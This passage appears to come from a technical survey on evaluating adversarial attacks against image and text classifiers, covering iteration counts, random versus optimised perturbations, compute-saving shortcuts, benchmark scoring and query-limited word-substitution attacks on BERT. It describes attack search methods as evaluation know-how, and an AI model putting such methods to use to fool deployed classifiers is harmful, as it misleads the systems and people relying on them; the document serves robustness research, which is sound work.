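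The table also shows that comparing attacks at the same iteration count can mislead. At 10 iterations, DiffPrivate looks almost harmless next to BoundStyle, but at 70 it leaves 41.7% accuracy, close to the 39.5% that BoundStyle leaves at 30. A comparison at 10 iterations would therefore mostly measure how quickly each attack takes effect. The similar accuracies don't show that the two are equally strong, because the attacks limit different quantities.

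The radii in this test were large. In one study, 181 participants judged BoundStyle images at this radius to show the same person only 33.2% of the time, compared with about 85% for unedited pairs. The recognition system did slightly better than the participants. Some of its errors at this radius may be reasonable responses to a face that has changed too much. Shapira and colleagues don't report how the iteration count affects the results at smaller radii.

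Weather and lighting attacks can need very different numbers of iterations. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, used gradients to optimise synthetic fog over satellite and aerial images. Attack success levelled off early on several architectures, and they chose 20 iterations. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, relit photographs with a few simulated lamps, each described by position, brightness and spread. Attack success kept rising until about 200 iterations.

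The fog attack has far more parameters than the lighting attack but needed about a tenth of the iterations, probably because the two use different search methods. The relighting program provides no gradients, so the lighting attack uses an evolutionary algorithm that tries a batch of lighting arrangements at each iteration and moves towards the best of them. Each of these iterations takes many passes through the model, so the gap in computation is even larger than the gap in iterations.

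When an attack has no radius, extra iterations may also change the image more. *ScoreAdv* (2025) generates adversarial images with a diffusion model and reports that more rounds of noise optimisation make the attack succeed more often but can degrade the image.

Recent results for Lp attacks vary just as widely. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that when PGD can fool a model within an L∞ ball, it often does so in fewer than ten iterations. On images that survive, the search often starts cycling through the same points, after which more iterations with the same settings achieve nothing.

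At the other extreme, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes L∞ attacks on models that process both images and text. Most of the improvement came in the first 10,000 steps, but going from 15,000 to 20,000 still added up to 2 or 3 points, so an L∞ limit alone evidently doesn't make an attack converge quickly. These attacks are meant to make a model report a chosen false identity, and they have to transfer to models they weren't optimised against. Both requirements are harder to meet than causing any error in a model the attacker can inspect.

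Some evidence that iteration count doesn't matter is weak because the step size shrinks as the count rises. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) raised the count from 10 to 50 at a perturbation limit of 10/255 and found only marginal gains. Its step size was the limit divided by the number of iterations, so the maximum total distance the attack could travel equaled the limit at every count. The test therefore didn't measure what happens when an attack can travel further.

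*RobustBlack* (2024), which tests attacks made without access to the target model, calls the effect of extra iterations negligible. For one attack, TI-FGSM, using five times as many iterations raised the success rate from 15.6% to 18.7% on a robust model and from 83.5% to 93.5% on a standard one. The 3-point gain on the robust model may not matter when the question is whether robust models collapse. But on the standard model, the share of failed attacks fell from 16.5% to 6.5%, a large difference for anyone reporting that share as robustness.

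The effect of adding attack steps also depends on the defence. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) varied the number of steps from 10 to 500 on several adversarially trained models. Two existing defences, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply as the steps increased, while the paper's own defence kept the highest accuracy throughout. A comparison at 10 steps would have understated that difference.

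Non-Lp attacks seem to need long runs more often, and the best evidence is the steady fall in measured robustness under recolouring across all eight of Laidlaw and Feizi's trained models. But whether an attack uses an Lp norm is a poor guide to its sensitivity in a particular case. The model's training, the step-size rule, the search method and the difficulty of the attacker's goal can each make a larger difference. An evaluator can't safely copy iteration counts from other papers, such as 50 for an L∞ attack and 300 for a warp, without testing both on the model being evaluated.

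### Random changes and optimised changes

The most extreme change of setting is to stop optimizing the attack. Kaufmann and colleagues did this with the eight core attacks of the 2023 ImageNet-UA, using randomly drawn attack parameters without refining them. They compared six versions of ResNet-50, three of which had trained on images altered by AugMix, DeepAugment or Mixup, methods that vary the training images without searching for worst cases. The table gives mean accuracy over the eight attacks.

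| ResNet-50 version | Random parameters | Optimised parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| Standard training | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| L2 adversarial training | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The standard model scores 12 points higher than the L2-trained model with random parameters, but more than 12 points lower with optimised parameters. The two adversarially trained models move from the bottom of the table to the top, and 10 of the 15 pairs of models change order. The order also changes among the three augmentation methods, where DeepAugment goes from first to last.

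Much of the standard model's lead under random changes comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images, which is 76.1% compared with 56.1% for the L2-trained model. Random changes leave the standard model with about 73% of its original accuracy and the L2-trained model with 77%, so the L2-trained model is already slightly ahead in relative terms. Optimised changes remove nearly all of the standard model's original accuracy but leave the L2-trained model with a quarter of its own.

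The random scores largely agree with results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of randomly generated noise, blur and weather, on which the two adversarially trained models also do worst. Someone who wants to know how a camera system copes with ordinary snowfall may prefer the random score, but it doesn't measure robustness to an attacker. A poorly optimised attack produces a number somewhere between the random score and a measure of that robustness.

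As part of their work on transfer attacks, Kaufmann and colleagues ran a smaller test on 1,000 images, which shows that the reversal isn't unique to ResNet-50.

| Model | Unaltered images | Random parameters | Optimised parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 69.2% | 6.5% |
| Swin-small, L∞-trained | 71.1% | 58.2% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 56.4% | 13.2% |

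The L∞-trained model is 16 points behind ConvNeXt under random changes and 9 points ahead under optimised ones. The effect of optimisation also varies between attacks. On the L∞-trained model, it lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 3.4% under Snow, but only from 57.7% to 47.8% under Gabor. Under Kaleidoscope, random parameters alone reduced accuracy to 10.2%, and optimisation lowered it to 5.1%.

The two tables also give different scores for a standard ResNet-50 under optimised attacks, 1.6% in the first and 13.2% in the second, with no explanation. The random scores are almost equal, at 55.2% and 56.4%, so a difference in radius is an unlikely cause. A weaker search in the second test could explain the difference, but the paper gives no separate settings for that test. The two optimised scores should be much the same, yet they differ by 11.6 points, nearly as much as the standard and L2-trained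 models differ in the first table.

Kaufmann and colleagues plot accuracy against optimisation, averaged over the core attacks and all their models, so their curve can't show a reversal like this. The standard and L2-trained ResNet-50s together average 49.2% accuracy with random parameters and 7.8% with optimised ones. A line between those two points doesn't show that the models swapped ranks, or at what stage.

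Averaging can also make a curve appear to flatten too soon. Suppose nine of ten models have fallen to zero accuracy and the tenth still loses 5 points each time the iterations double. The average then falls by only half a point per doubling, so its curve looks nearly flat. Yet the tenth model is the most robust and the one an evaluator most wants to measure. Separate curves for each model and attack would avoid both problems, and an evaluator who runs the benchmark already has the data to draw them.

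### Which comparisons survive a change of settings

Laidlaw and Feizi's tables cover eight trained models under eight attacks and combinations of attacks, which gives 28 pairs of models per attack and 224 in total. Raising the iteration count from 100 to 300 changed the order of 11 pairs, all of them models within 2.7 points of each other at 100 iterations. The order of the eight models didn't change under the L∞ attack or either version of recolouring when each was used alone.

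All 11 reversals involved a model trained against recolouring combined with another attack. The clearest case is the model trained against all three attacks. At 100 iterations, it had the highest accuracy of any model under the attack it was trained on, at 8.8%. At 300 iterations, its accuracy was 3.6% and it ranked fourth, behind TRADES, which was trained without warped or recoloured images. Running only 100 iterations would therefore have made training on the combined attack look like the best defence against it.

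Claims that a defence works against the attack it was trained on deserve the most suspicion, because the defence could adapt to that attack's particular settings during training. Testing with more iterations than were used in training is the minimum, and testing with a different search method is better.

The 2.7-point figure isn't a general safety margin, because it comes from one dataset and from attacks that were already fairly strong at 100 iterations. A 12-point lead can reverse when the first attack does no searching, as happened with the standard ResNet-50. Leads can also disappear when the search method changes. One CIFAR-10 model's threefold lead under PPGD shrank to almost nothing under LPA, the stronger of the two perceptual attacks.

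Measured accuracy can only be too high, so evaluators can test a ranking efficiently by strengthening the attack on the higher-scoring model. When model A scores 30% and model B scores 20%, for example, a stronger attack on B can only widen the gap, while a stronger attack on A could reverse the ranking. If A still scores above 20% after more iterations, more restarts and a second search method, the ranking has passed the tests most likely to overturn it. If A falls to 15%, the evaluator has to attack B just as hard before drawing any conclusion.

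By this standard, the advantage of L2 training over standard training is fairly secure. A stronger attack would have to remove almost nine tenths of the L2-trained ResNet-50's remaining accuracy to bring it down to 1.6%. DINOv2's first place in the 2023 results is much less secure, since a 7% fall in its score would end it.

The scores are less stable than the rankings. On the TRADES model, accuracy under recolouring plus L∞ fell by 7 points between 100 and 300 iterations, yet the model remained the most robust of the eight by a wide margin. Its 29% accuracy applies only to the 100-iteration attack, so it can't be compared with a figure from another paper that used a longer one.

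## Running many attacks with limited compute

A single attack may need hundreds of iterations per image, and a benchmark such as ImageNet-UA repeats this for several attacks and radii. Evaluators therefore look for ways to reduce compute, but some of these make models look more robust than they are.

### The cost of a suite

Testing one model takes

total iterations = images × attacks × radii × iterations per run × runs per attack

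Running eight attacks on 10,000 images at three radii, with 100 iterations per run and one run per attack, takes 24 million iterations, or 48 million passes through the model. Five runs per attack would take 120 million iterations.

At 500 iterations a second, the suite above would take about 13 hours for one model, or 67 hours with five runs of each attack. Rendering the snow or the warp would add to that. The rate is based on timings in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues attacked 42 pretrained image models on 994 images, with ten runs per image. Runs of 200 iterations took 41.03 GPU-hours in total, or somewhat over 500 iterations a second.

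A pass also takes longer in some models than in others. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) allowed about 800 backward passes for attacks on its own defence and 5,000 for attacks on the adversarially trained comparison models, because its defence took longer per pass. This equalises computing time, but the attack on the slower model gets fewer passes. The paper checked that larger budgets hardly lowered its defence's accuracy, and other evaluations that equalise time this way should include the same check.

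The table compares the main economies. The last two savings come from worked examples below.

| Economy | Iterations saved | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 images instead of 10,000 | 75% | Twice the sampling error |
| One radius instead of three | 67% | Missing a change in ranking at other radii |
| 40 iterations instead of 100 | 60% | Accuracy too high by an unknown amount |
| Stopping each run at its first success | About 60% | None, if the model has no random components |
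| Giving up on images that look hard to attack | About 60% | Missing images that only a longer search would break |

### Fewer images or fewer iterations

If a model has robust accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that. For an accuracy of 30%, the eight-attack suite gives these figures:

| Images | Iterations for the suite | 95% margin |
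|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 million | ±0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 12 million | ±1.3 points |
| 2,500 | 6 million | ±1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 million | ±2.8 points |
| 200 | 0.48 million | ±6.4 points |

Evaluators can calculate this error in advance. The size of the error from cutting iterations remains unknown until someone runs the longer attack.

A short attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. Huang and colleagues measured the share of each model's correctly classified images that survived an L2 attack. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the share was 60.1% after 10 iterations and 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, it fell by only 2.0 points between 10 and 200 iterations. Attacking 10,000 images for 10 iterations takes as much compute as attacking 500 images for 200. For ViT-B/16, the first option would give a precise estimate about 50 points too high,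 while the second would give one within 2 or 3 points of 8.4%.

These results also show that giving every model the same short attack doesn't make a comparison fair. Of the 42 models, 17 lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 iterations, and survival rates at 10 iterations did not predict which ones would.

Testing every model on the same images makes it possible to detect differences between models with a smaller sample. Suppose that model A withstands the attack on 300 of 1,000 images and model B on 270. With separate samples, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±4 points. If both models were tested on the same images and their results differed on only 90, 60 in A's favour and 30 in B's, the margin would fall to about ±1.8 points and the difference would be statistically significant.

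### An evaluation that cut both

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a new final layer for robust classifiers, which compares an image's features with typical features of each class. With only one GPU, Wang cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, which together removed 90% of the iterations. Wang also left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, judging it too weak to matter.

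Wang justifies this by arguing that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps, and that extra steps break few of the others. The resulting scores were about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Wang argues that the difference doesn't affect the comparisons because every model faced the same settings.

The 0.5-point gap is weak evidence that 40 steps are enough. Sampling a quarter of the images could by itself move a score of 70% by about 1.5 points in either direction, which could hide a larger effect of the shorter attack. The new layer also includes an abrupt step that, as Wang acknowledges, obfuscates gradients, so it may need a longer attack than the models it is meant to improve. To deal with this, Wang attacked smoother substitutes for the layer and added a gradient-free attack, but neither shows whether 40 steps are enough. The reported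 gains range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and the smallest is a net difference of about ten images.

An evaluator could test the justification on a few hundred images:

1. For each model, draw 500 images at random from those that survived 40 steps.
2. Attack them again with complete runs of 100 and 400 steps, without continuing the old run.
3. Compare the share that breaks in each model.

Suppose the original model scored 70% under a shorter attack and the new one scored 72%. If the longer attack breaks 1% of the inputs that the original model still classified correctly and 5% of those that the new model did, the scores fall to 69.3% and 68.4%, and the ranking reverses.

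Even if the justification holds for Wang's L∞ attacks, it may not hold for other types of change. On Laidlaw and Feizi's TRADES model, for example, recolouring needed a much longer run than the L∞ attack. Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size when the run is shorter, while many non-Lp attacks use a fixed step size. Cutting the 2023 ImageNet-UA attacks from 100 iterations to 40 would reduce the farthest Elastic can move, at the medium radius, from 1.2 times the radius to 0.48 times, and Snow from 0.67 times to 0.27 times.

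### Dropping inputs that are already broken

An attack can stop working on an image once it finds a permitted version that fools the model, because further iterations can't change the result. Suppose 30% of 10,000 images survive all 100 iterations and the rest fail after 15 on average. Stopping at the first success takes 405,000 iterations instead of a million. The saving shrinks as models get more robust, and robust models need the most careful testing.

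An evaluator can save more compute by starting with the smallest radius. Any δ permitted at a small radius is also permitted at a larger one, so an image that fails at the low radius also counts as failed at the medium and high radii. This requires random elements, such as the positions of the snowflakes, to stay the same across radii or be part of what the attacker may choose.

Many evaluations also skip images that the model gets wrong before the attack. This is safe when the unaltered image is in the permitted set, as it is for an Lp ball. Glitch turns every image grey, so an error on the colour original doesn't prove the model would fail on a permitted image. The evaluator should state whether such images count as failures.

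### Spending iterations unevenly

Images that survive the first run differ in how close they are to being misclassified. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to decide where to spend the remaining iterations. It ranks images by a margin loss, which is higher when a wrong class is closer to overtaking the correct one.

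1. Attack every image for 25 iterations. Before the attack proper, take a few steps that push the model's class scores in a random direction, which gives a varied set of starting points.
2. Record which directions led to successful attacks and favour similar ones in later runs.
3. Before each new run, rank the surviving images by loss and skip those with the lowest values. The share skipped is 10% before the second run, 20% before the third, and so on up to 90%, then 93.5% and 97%.
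4. Make each run five iterations longer than the last, up to 50.

For 1,000 images that never fail, the schedule takes about 215,000 iterations, not counting the steps that choose starting points. Giving every image 12 runs of these lengths would take 525,000.

Across nearly 50 L∞ defences, Adaptive Auto Attack left accuracy about 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack on average, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. Much of the saving in forward passes comes from omitting a gradient-free attack. On the first model in the comparison, about 6,600 of 10,000 images survived AutoAttack. Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, makes 5,000 queries on each of them, which accounts for roughly 33 million of AutoAttack's 51 million forward passes. An evaluator who suspects gradient masking would still want to run Square Attack on a sample of images.

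The savings were smaller on models that are hard to search. On the Feature Scatter defence, the method used 2.7 times fewer forward passes and only 1.5 times fewer backward passes. Starting points mattered more than run length on some of these models. With 100 iterations per image, ordinary PGD left the Interpolation defence at 66.7% accuracy, while random starts in the space of class scores left it at 49.4%. Adaptive Auto Attack reduced its accuracy to 36.2%.

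The evidence for the ranking comes from L∞ attacks. Liu and colleagues attacked five models for 2,000 iterations and found that the images that eventually failed tended to have high losses early on. A low loss may be less informative for a warp or a rotation, because the search may only be stuck at a low local maximum. An evaluator who adapts the method should attack every image from several starting points before skipping any, then attack a random sample of the skipped images for the full number of iterations.

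Uneven spending can also help when there are too many models to test thoroughly. Huang and colleagues use a short attack to pick the models that most need a long one, based on a quantity they call drift:

drift = (margin lost after 10 iterations − margin lost after one step) / margin loss predicted by the gradient at the original image

If one step lowers the margin by 1.5, ten iterations lower it by 2.5, and the gradient predicts a drop of 2, the drift is 0.5. High drift means the attack gained a lot by changing direction after its first step, so further iterations may gain more. The 11 models with the highest median drift were all among the 17 that later lost at least 20 points. Picking the 11 with the highest survival rates found 5 of the 17, about as many as picking at random. The study tested only L2 and L∞ attacks, so drift is unproven as a guide for warps or weather.

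### Short attacks in MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attacks at 20 radii each. The attacks include warping, recolouring, JPEG and LPIPS-limited changes as well as Lp noise. For each image, a binary search found the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, which takes at most five runs per attack instead of 20. This assumes that an attack that works at one radius also works at every larger one. If a weak attack would succeed at the eighth radius but fails at the tenth, a binary search that tries the tenth first never tests the eighth and overestimates the image's robustness.

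Anyone copying the benchmark's settings should distinguish those for training from those for evaluation. Dai and colleagues give 20 iterations with a step size of ε/18 for training. This setting applies to most of the reference models used for the scores and to the L2 and L∞ models in a separate study of architecture and training data. Twenty steps of this size can cover at most 20/18, or about 1.1, radii. That barely passes the travel check for an attack that starts at the centre of the permitted set and fails it for a random start.

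For evaluation, the warping and recolouring attacks run for 20 iterations and the LPIPS attacks for 40, with no step size reported. The Lp attacks use AutoAttack's default settings, and the Elastic and JPEG attacks use those of Kang and colleagues. The separate study evaluates L2 and L∞ robustness with only 10 steps of ε/8, so an attack can move at most 1.25 times the radius ε in total.

Twenty iterations are probably too few for recolouring, since even 100 weren't enough in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests. The reported accuracies under that attack are therefore likely to be too high. The effect on the leaderboard is harder to predict, because its scores are ratios:

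score = 100 × accuracy of the model / accuracy of a reference model trained against that attack

A weak attack inflates both measured accuracies, and the error cancels in their ratio only if it inflates both by the same factor. If the true accuracies are 10% and 40%, the score should be 25 (100 × 10/40). Measured accuracies of 15% and 60% also give 25, but 20% and 50% give 40.

### Equal budgets in AttackBench

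AttackBench compares attacks by giving each the same number of passes through the model. Cinà and colleagues wrap the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass, stops the attack after 2,000 passes on an image, and keeps the best result so far, so the attack's own code doesn't have to change. An attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration gets 1,000 iterations, or 200 in each of five runs.

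AttackBench then measures how close each attack comes to the best result that any of the attacks found on each image. It plots accuracy against radius for the attack and for this combined best, up to the radius ε₀ where the combined best reaches zero accuracy. With ρ₀ as the accuracy on unaltered images, the score is

optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the best curve)

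If ρ₀ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, and the areas are 4.5 and 3, optimality is 4.5/6, or 75%.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to show how much implementations of the same attack can differ. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. The full AttackBench paper traces this gap to the default number of random starts, five in ART and one in AdvLib. The extra starts used up the budget before the attack could try smaller radii, so ART's version might do much better with more passes. The loss function also mattered. On ImageNet with an L∞ limit, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while AdvLib's version scored 97% with the DLR loss.

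AttackBench covers only gradient-based Lp attacks. Extending it to non-Lp attacks would require at least these changes:

1. The attack would have to return its parameters δ as well as the image. AttackBench measures the distance between two images, which doesn't give the size of a warp or the brightness of snow.
2. The counter would have to include other networks. Perceptual PGD spends most of its roughly 1,000 passes on the LPIPS network, and a counter on the classifier alone would record about 80.
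3. Someone would have to set a largest radius for attacks that never reduce accuracy to zero.

Computing time would be a useful second measure, since two attacks with the same number of passes can take very different times to render their images. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) compare attacks by the size of the perturbation plus a weighted time term. They built 576 attacks from interchangeable parts, and none was the best at every budget.

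Equal budgets make sense for comparing attacks, but they waste passes when testing a model. Scionis and colleagues instead divide one total budget among many attacks. Starting with an empty suite, they repeatedly add a new attack or give more passes to one already chosen, whichever raises optimality most per extra pass. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes, because more would rarely help. With 4,000 passes per image, their L2 suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models not used to build it, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. Their L1 suite did so on 8 of the 13 models with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000.

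A small budget can therefore be enough to show that a model isn't robust. If accuracy falls to 5% after 4,000 passes, running the attack for longer can't raise it. But if accuracy is still 60%, the model needs testing with the larger budget before anyone relies on the result.

### How one weak attack affects the final score

A suite's results can be combined in two common ways. Let sᵢₖ be 1 if image i survives attack k and 0 if it doesn't, with N images and K attacks:

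mean accuracy = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ sᵢₖ

union accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over k of sᵢₖ

The mean treats each attack separately. The union counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails, which suits cases where an attacker can choose among the types of change.

A weak attack adds one eighth of its error to a mean over eight attacks. If a weak Elastic attack leaves 60% accuracy when a proper one would leave 20%, the mean is 5 points too high. The effect on union accuracy depends on which images the weak attack missed. If the other seven attacks break all of those images, union accuracy doesn't change. But suppose 10% of images survive the other seven, and a proper Elastic attack would break four fifths of those. The true union accuracy is then 2%, but if the weak attack breaks none of them, the measured union accuracy is 10%, five times the true value.

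Dai and colleagues object that one inherently difficult attack can dominate a union of attacks. Kaleidoscope could do this, because its patterns cause many errors even before optimisation. Their alternative worst-case score is the lowest of a model's ratios to the reference models. The highest average ratio was 67.76, but no worst-case score exceeded 3.30. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on the average. In several of their training experiments, Elastic largely determined the worst-case score, so an under-optimised Elastic attack could have distorted it far more than the average.

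The choice of score also affects how much compute the evaluation needs. A mean requires running every attack on every image, while a union lets the evaluator skip the remaining attacks once one has broken an image. If each of eight attacks breaks half of the images it receives, 10,000 images need about 20,000 attack runs instead of 80,000. The evaluator can then use the saved iterations on the few images that no attack has broken, where a stronger search can still change the union.

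## Edit limits and query budgets in text attacks

Text attacks have no direct equivalent of an L∞ radius, because a word can't change by a small fraction the way a pixel value can change by 8/255. Instead, the evaluator sets rules for which rewordings count and limits how many the attack may try on the model. Much of the evidence comes from attacks that replace words with synonyms to fool a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative.

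### Limits on edits and meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides the limits on text attacks into four types. Overlap limits cap how much the characters may differ from the original. Semantic limits require the text to keep its meaning, grammatical limits forbid new errors, and non-suspicion limits require that readers not notice the change. An edit limit alone isn't enough, because changing "good" to "bad" is a single edit that reverses the correct label, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word.

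Attacks usually check meaning automatically. They represent each word, or the whole text, as a vector and require the cosine of the angle θ between the old vector u and the new vector v to exceed a threshold. For vectors of length one,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so a minimum cosine is a radius in another form. A minimum of 0.5 permits any word within a distance of 1, and a minimum of 0.9 permits only words within 0.45. A higher threshold is therefore stricter, whereas a higher radius is looser.

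If each of a text's W words has T permitted substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 possible altered texts, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Searching for a Search Method*. A sentence of 20 words with 10 substitutes each has about 7 × 10²⁰. Allowing at most two changed words reduces this to 19,200, few enough to test them all.

### Counting queries in a word-substitution attack

In place of iterations, the evaluator counts queries. One query submits one text to the classifier and normally takes one forward pass.

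Suppose a classifier gives "A slow but charming film" a 90% probability of being positive, and the attack succeeds if it gets that below 50%. The attack leaves common words such as "a" and "but" alone. It may replace each of the other three words once, with "unhurried" or "leisurely" for "slow", "pleasant" or "likeable" for "charming", and "movie" or "picture" for "film". Greedy search keeps only the best text after each round:

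1. Try all six single replacements. The lowest probabilities are 70% for "pleasant" and 74% for "picture", so keep "A slow but pleasant film".
2. Try the four replacements for "slow" and "film" in that sentence. The best is "picture", at 62%, so keep it.
3. Try the two replacements for "slow". The better one gives 60%, and the attack fails after 12 queries.

Beam search keeps several texts after each round. With a beam width of 2, it runs as follows:

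1. Try the same six replacements, but keep both the "pleasant" and the "picture" sentence.
2. Try four further replacements in each, for eight queries. "A slow but likeable picture" scores 44%, and the attack succeeds after 14 queries.

Greedy search never tested the successful sentence because it had already chosen "pleasant". *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) found the same weakness in attacks on systems that infer a program from examples. Greedy search missed attacks that needed two edits, because the first edit looked harmless on its own. Beam search with a width of 32 succeeded in every test where exhaustive search did.

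A cheaper variant of greedy search first ranks the words, for example by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. It then replaces them in that order. For a 20-word text with 10 substitutes per word, replacing five words takes these numbers of queries:

| Search | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | 20 + 5 × 10 | 70 |
| Greedy | 200 + 190 + 180 + 170 + 160 | 900 |
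| Beam, width 8 | 200 + 8 × (190 + 180 + 170 + 160) | 5,800 |

If longer texts also need proportionally more replacements, the number of queries grows linearly with length for the ranked search and quadratically for the other two.

### Tightening the limits to match human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested whether two well-known attacks stayed within their intended limits. TextFooler uses greedy search with word ranking, and GeneticAttack combines and mutates a population of altered texts. Raters judged on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one review, TextFooler turned a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. *Elephant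 in the Room* (2020) likewise found that most attacks it examined produced unnatural language and didn't properly preserve the original label.

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but used human ratings to set stricter limits, as evaluators can also do for image radii. They raised the minimum cosine similarity for words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for whole texts at 0.98, and rejected any text with new grammatical errors. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned separately on each dataset. Raters judged only the three review datasets.

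| Dataset | Meaning rating, original → strict | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the MR reviews, the share of inputs that survived the attack rose from 13.4% to 89.4% with the same model and search method. The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised attack success to between 52.9% and 87.1%, compared with 22.9% to 45.0% without the threshold for whole texts. Removing the grammar check added less than 2 percentage points.

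The low success rates don't prove that BERT resists rewording in general. A strict threshold can reject good synonyms along with bad ones, and the attack only replaced individual words, without rephrasing sentences. Some of the altered texts may also have changed the meaning, even though the average rating was 4.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds a similar drop for an attack that rewords questions so that a language model gives answers that conflict with the text it was given. The attack uses a cosine threshold as a low-compute filter during the search, then tests whether the old and new questions imply each other. On Gemma3-1b, a small Google model, the success rate fell from 100% before the final test to between 7% and 20% after it, depending on the cosine threshold. The published rates would fit one to three surviving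 attacks out of about 15, so the differences between thresholds mean little.

Some evaluators now ask a language model to judge similarity. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has a model score each pair of sentences from 1 to 10 and describes the choice of minimum score as a trade-off between attack success and closeness to the original. Human raters are still a useful check. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) used 349 raters to test whether rewritten statements fitted a summary of the original as well as the original did. The researchers excluded 70 of the 293 rewrites by people but none of those by language models, so people evidently don't always preserve the meaning when they rewrite a statement.

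### Comparing search methods fairly

When a new attack changes both the search and the limits, a higher success rate could come from either. Yoo and colleagues separated these effects by running each search method with the same substitutes and limits. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no cap on queries. The columns are three search spaces, which take substitutes from nearby word vectors, the WordNet dictionary or the HowNet dictionary. Particle swarm search changes a population of texts and mixes each with the best ones found so far.

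| Search | Word vectors: success (queries) | WordNet: success (queries) | HowNet: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking (deletion) | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

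Success rates differed by 54 points between search spaces for greedy search, and by 7 to 21 points between search methods within a column. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, so they exclude failed ones, which often use the most queries.

On MR reviews, Morris and colleagues found an even larger gap between the effect of edit limits and the effect of the search method. Replacing TextFooler's search with GeneticAttack's raised success from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict limits and from 91.1% to 95.0% under the original ones, but used more than 40 times as many queries. Loosening the limits added at least 80 percentage points with either search. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but that advantage evidently came from looser limits.

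The best search method also depends on the query budget. Yoo and colleagues plotted attack success against the maximum number of queries per text, up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both sets of reviews, ranked searches did better at small budgets, but plain greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. At the smallest budgets, replacing words in random order beat ranking them by deletion, which uses one query per word before it replaces anything.

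Some recent work includes a query budget in the test. *LBA* (2026) defines the attack's task as finding the most fluent and similar text that changes the predicted label within a set number of queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares attacks at budgets from 50 to 500 queries. With 100 queries on Yelp reviews, its own attack succeeded against BERT 9.7% of the time, while five older attacks succeeded 5.8% to 7.4% of the time. These rates are far below those in the table above, but the attacks had fewer queries and could use only the predicted label, not its probability.

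Reporting success alone can hide these differences. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), three attacks on one classifier with 91.6% clean accuracy gave these results:

| Attack | Accuracy left | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 82.2% | 8.5% | 0.91 | 27 |
| BAE | 73.9% | 6.7% | 0.92 | 114 |
| GAversary | 56.9% | 13.1% | 0.88 | 204 |

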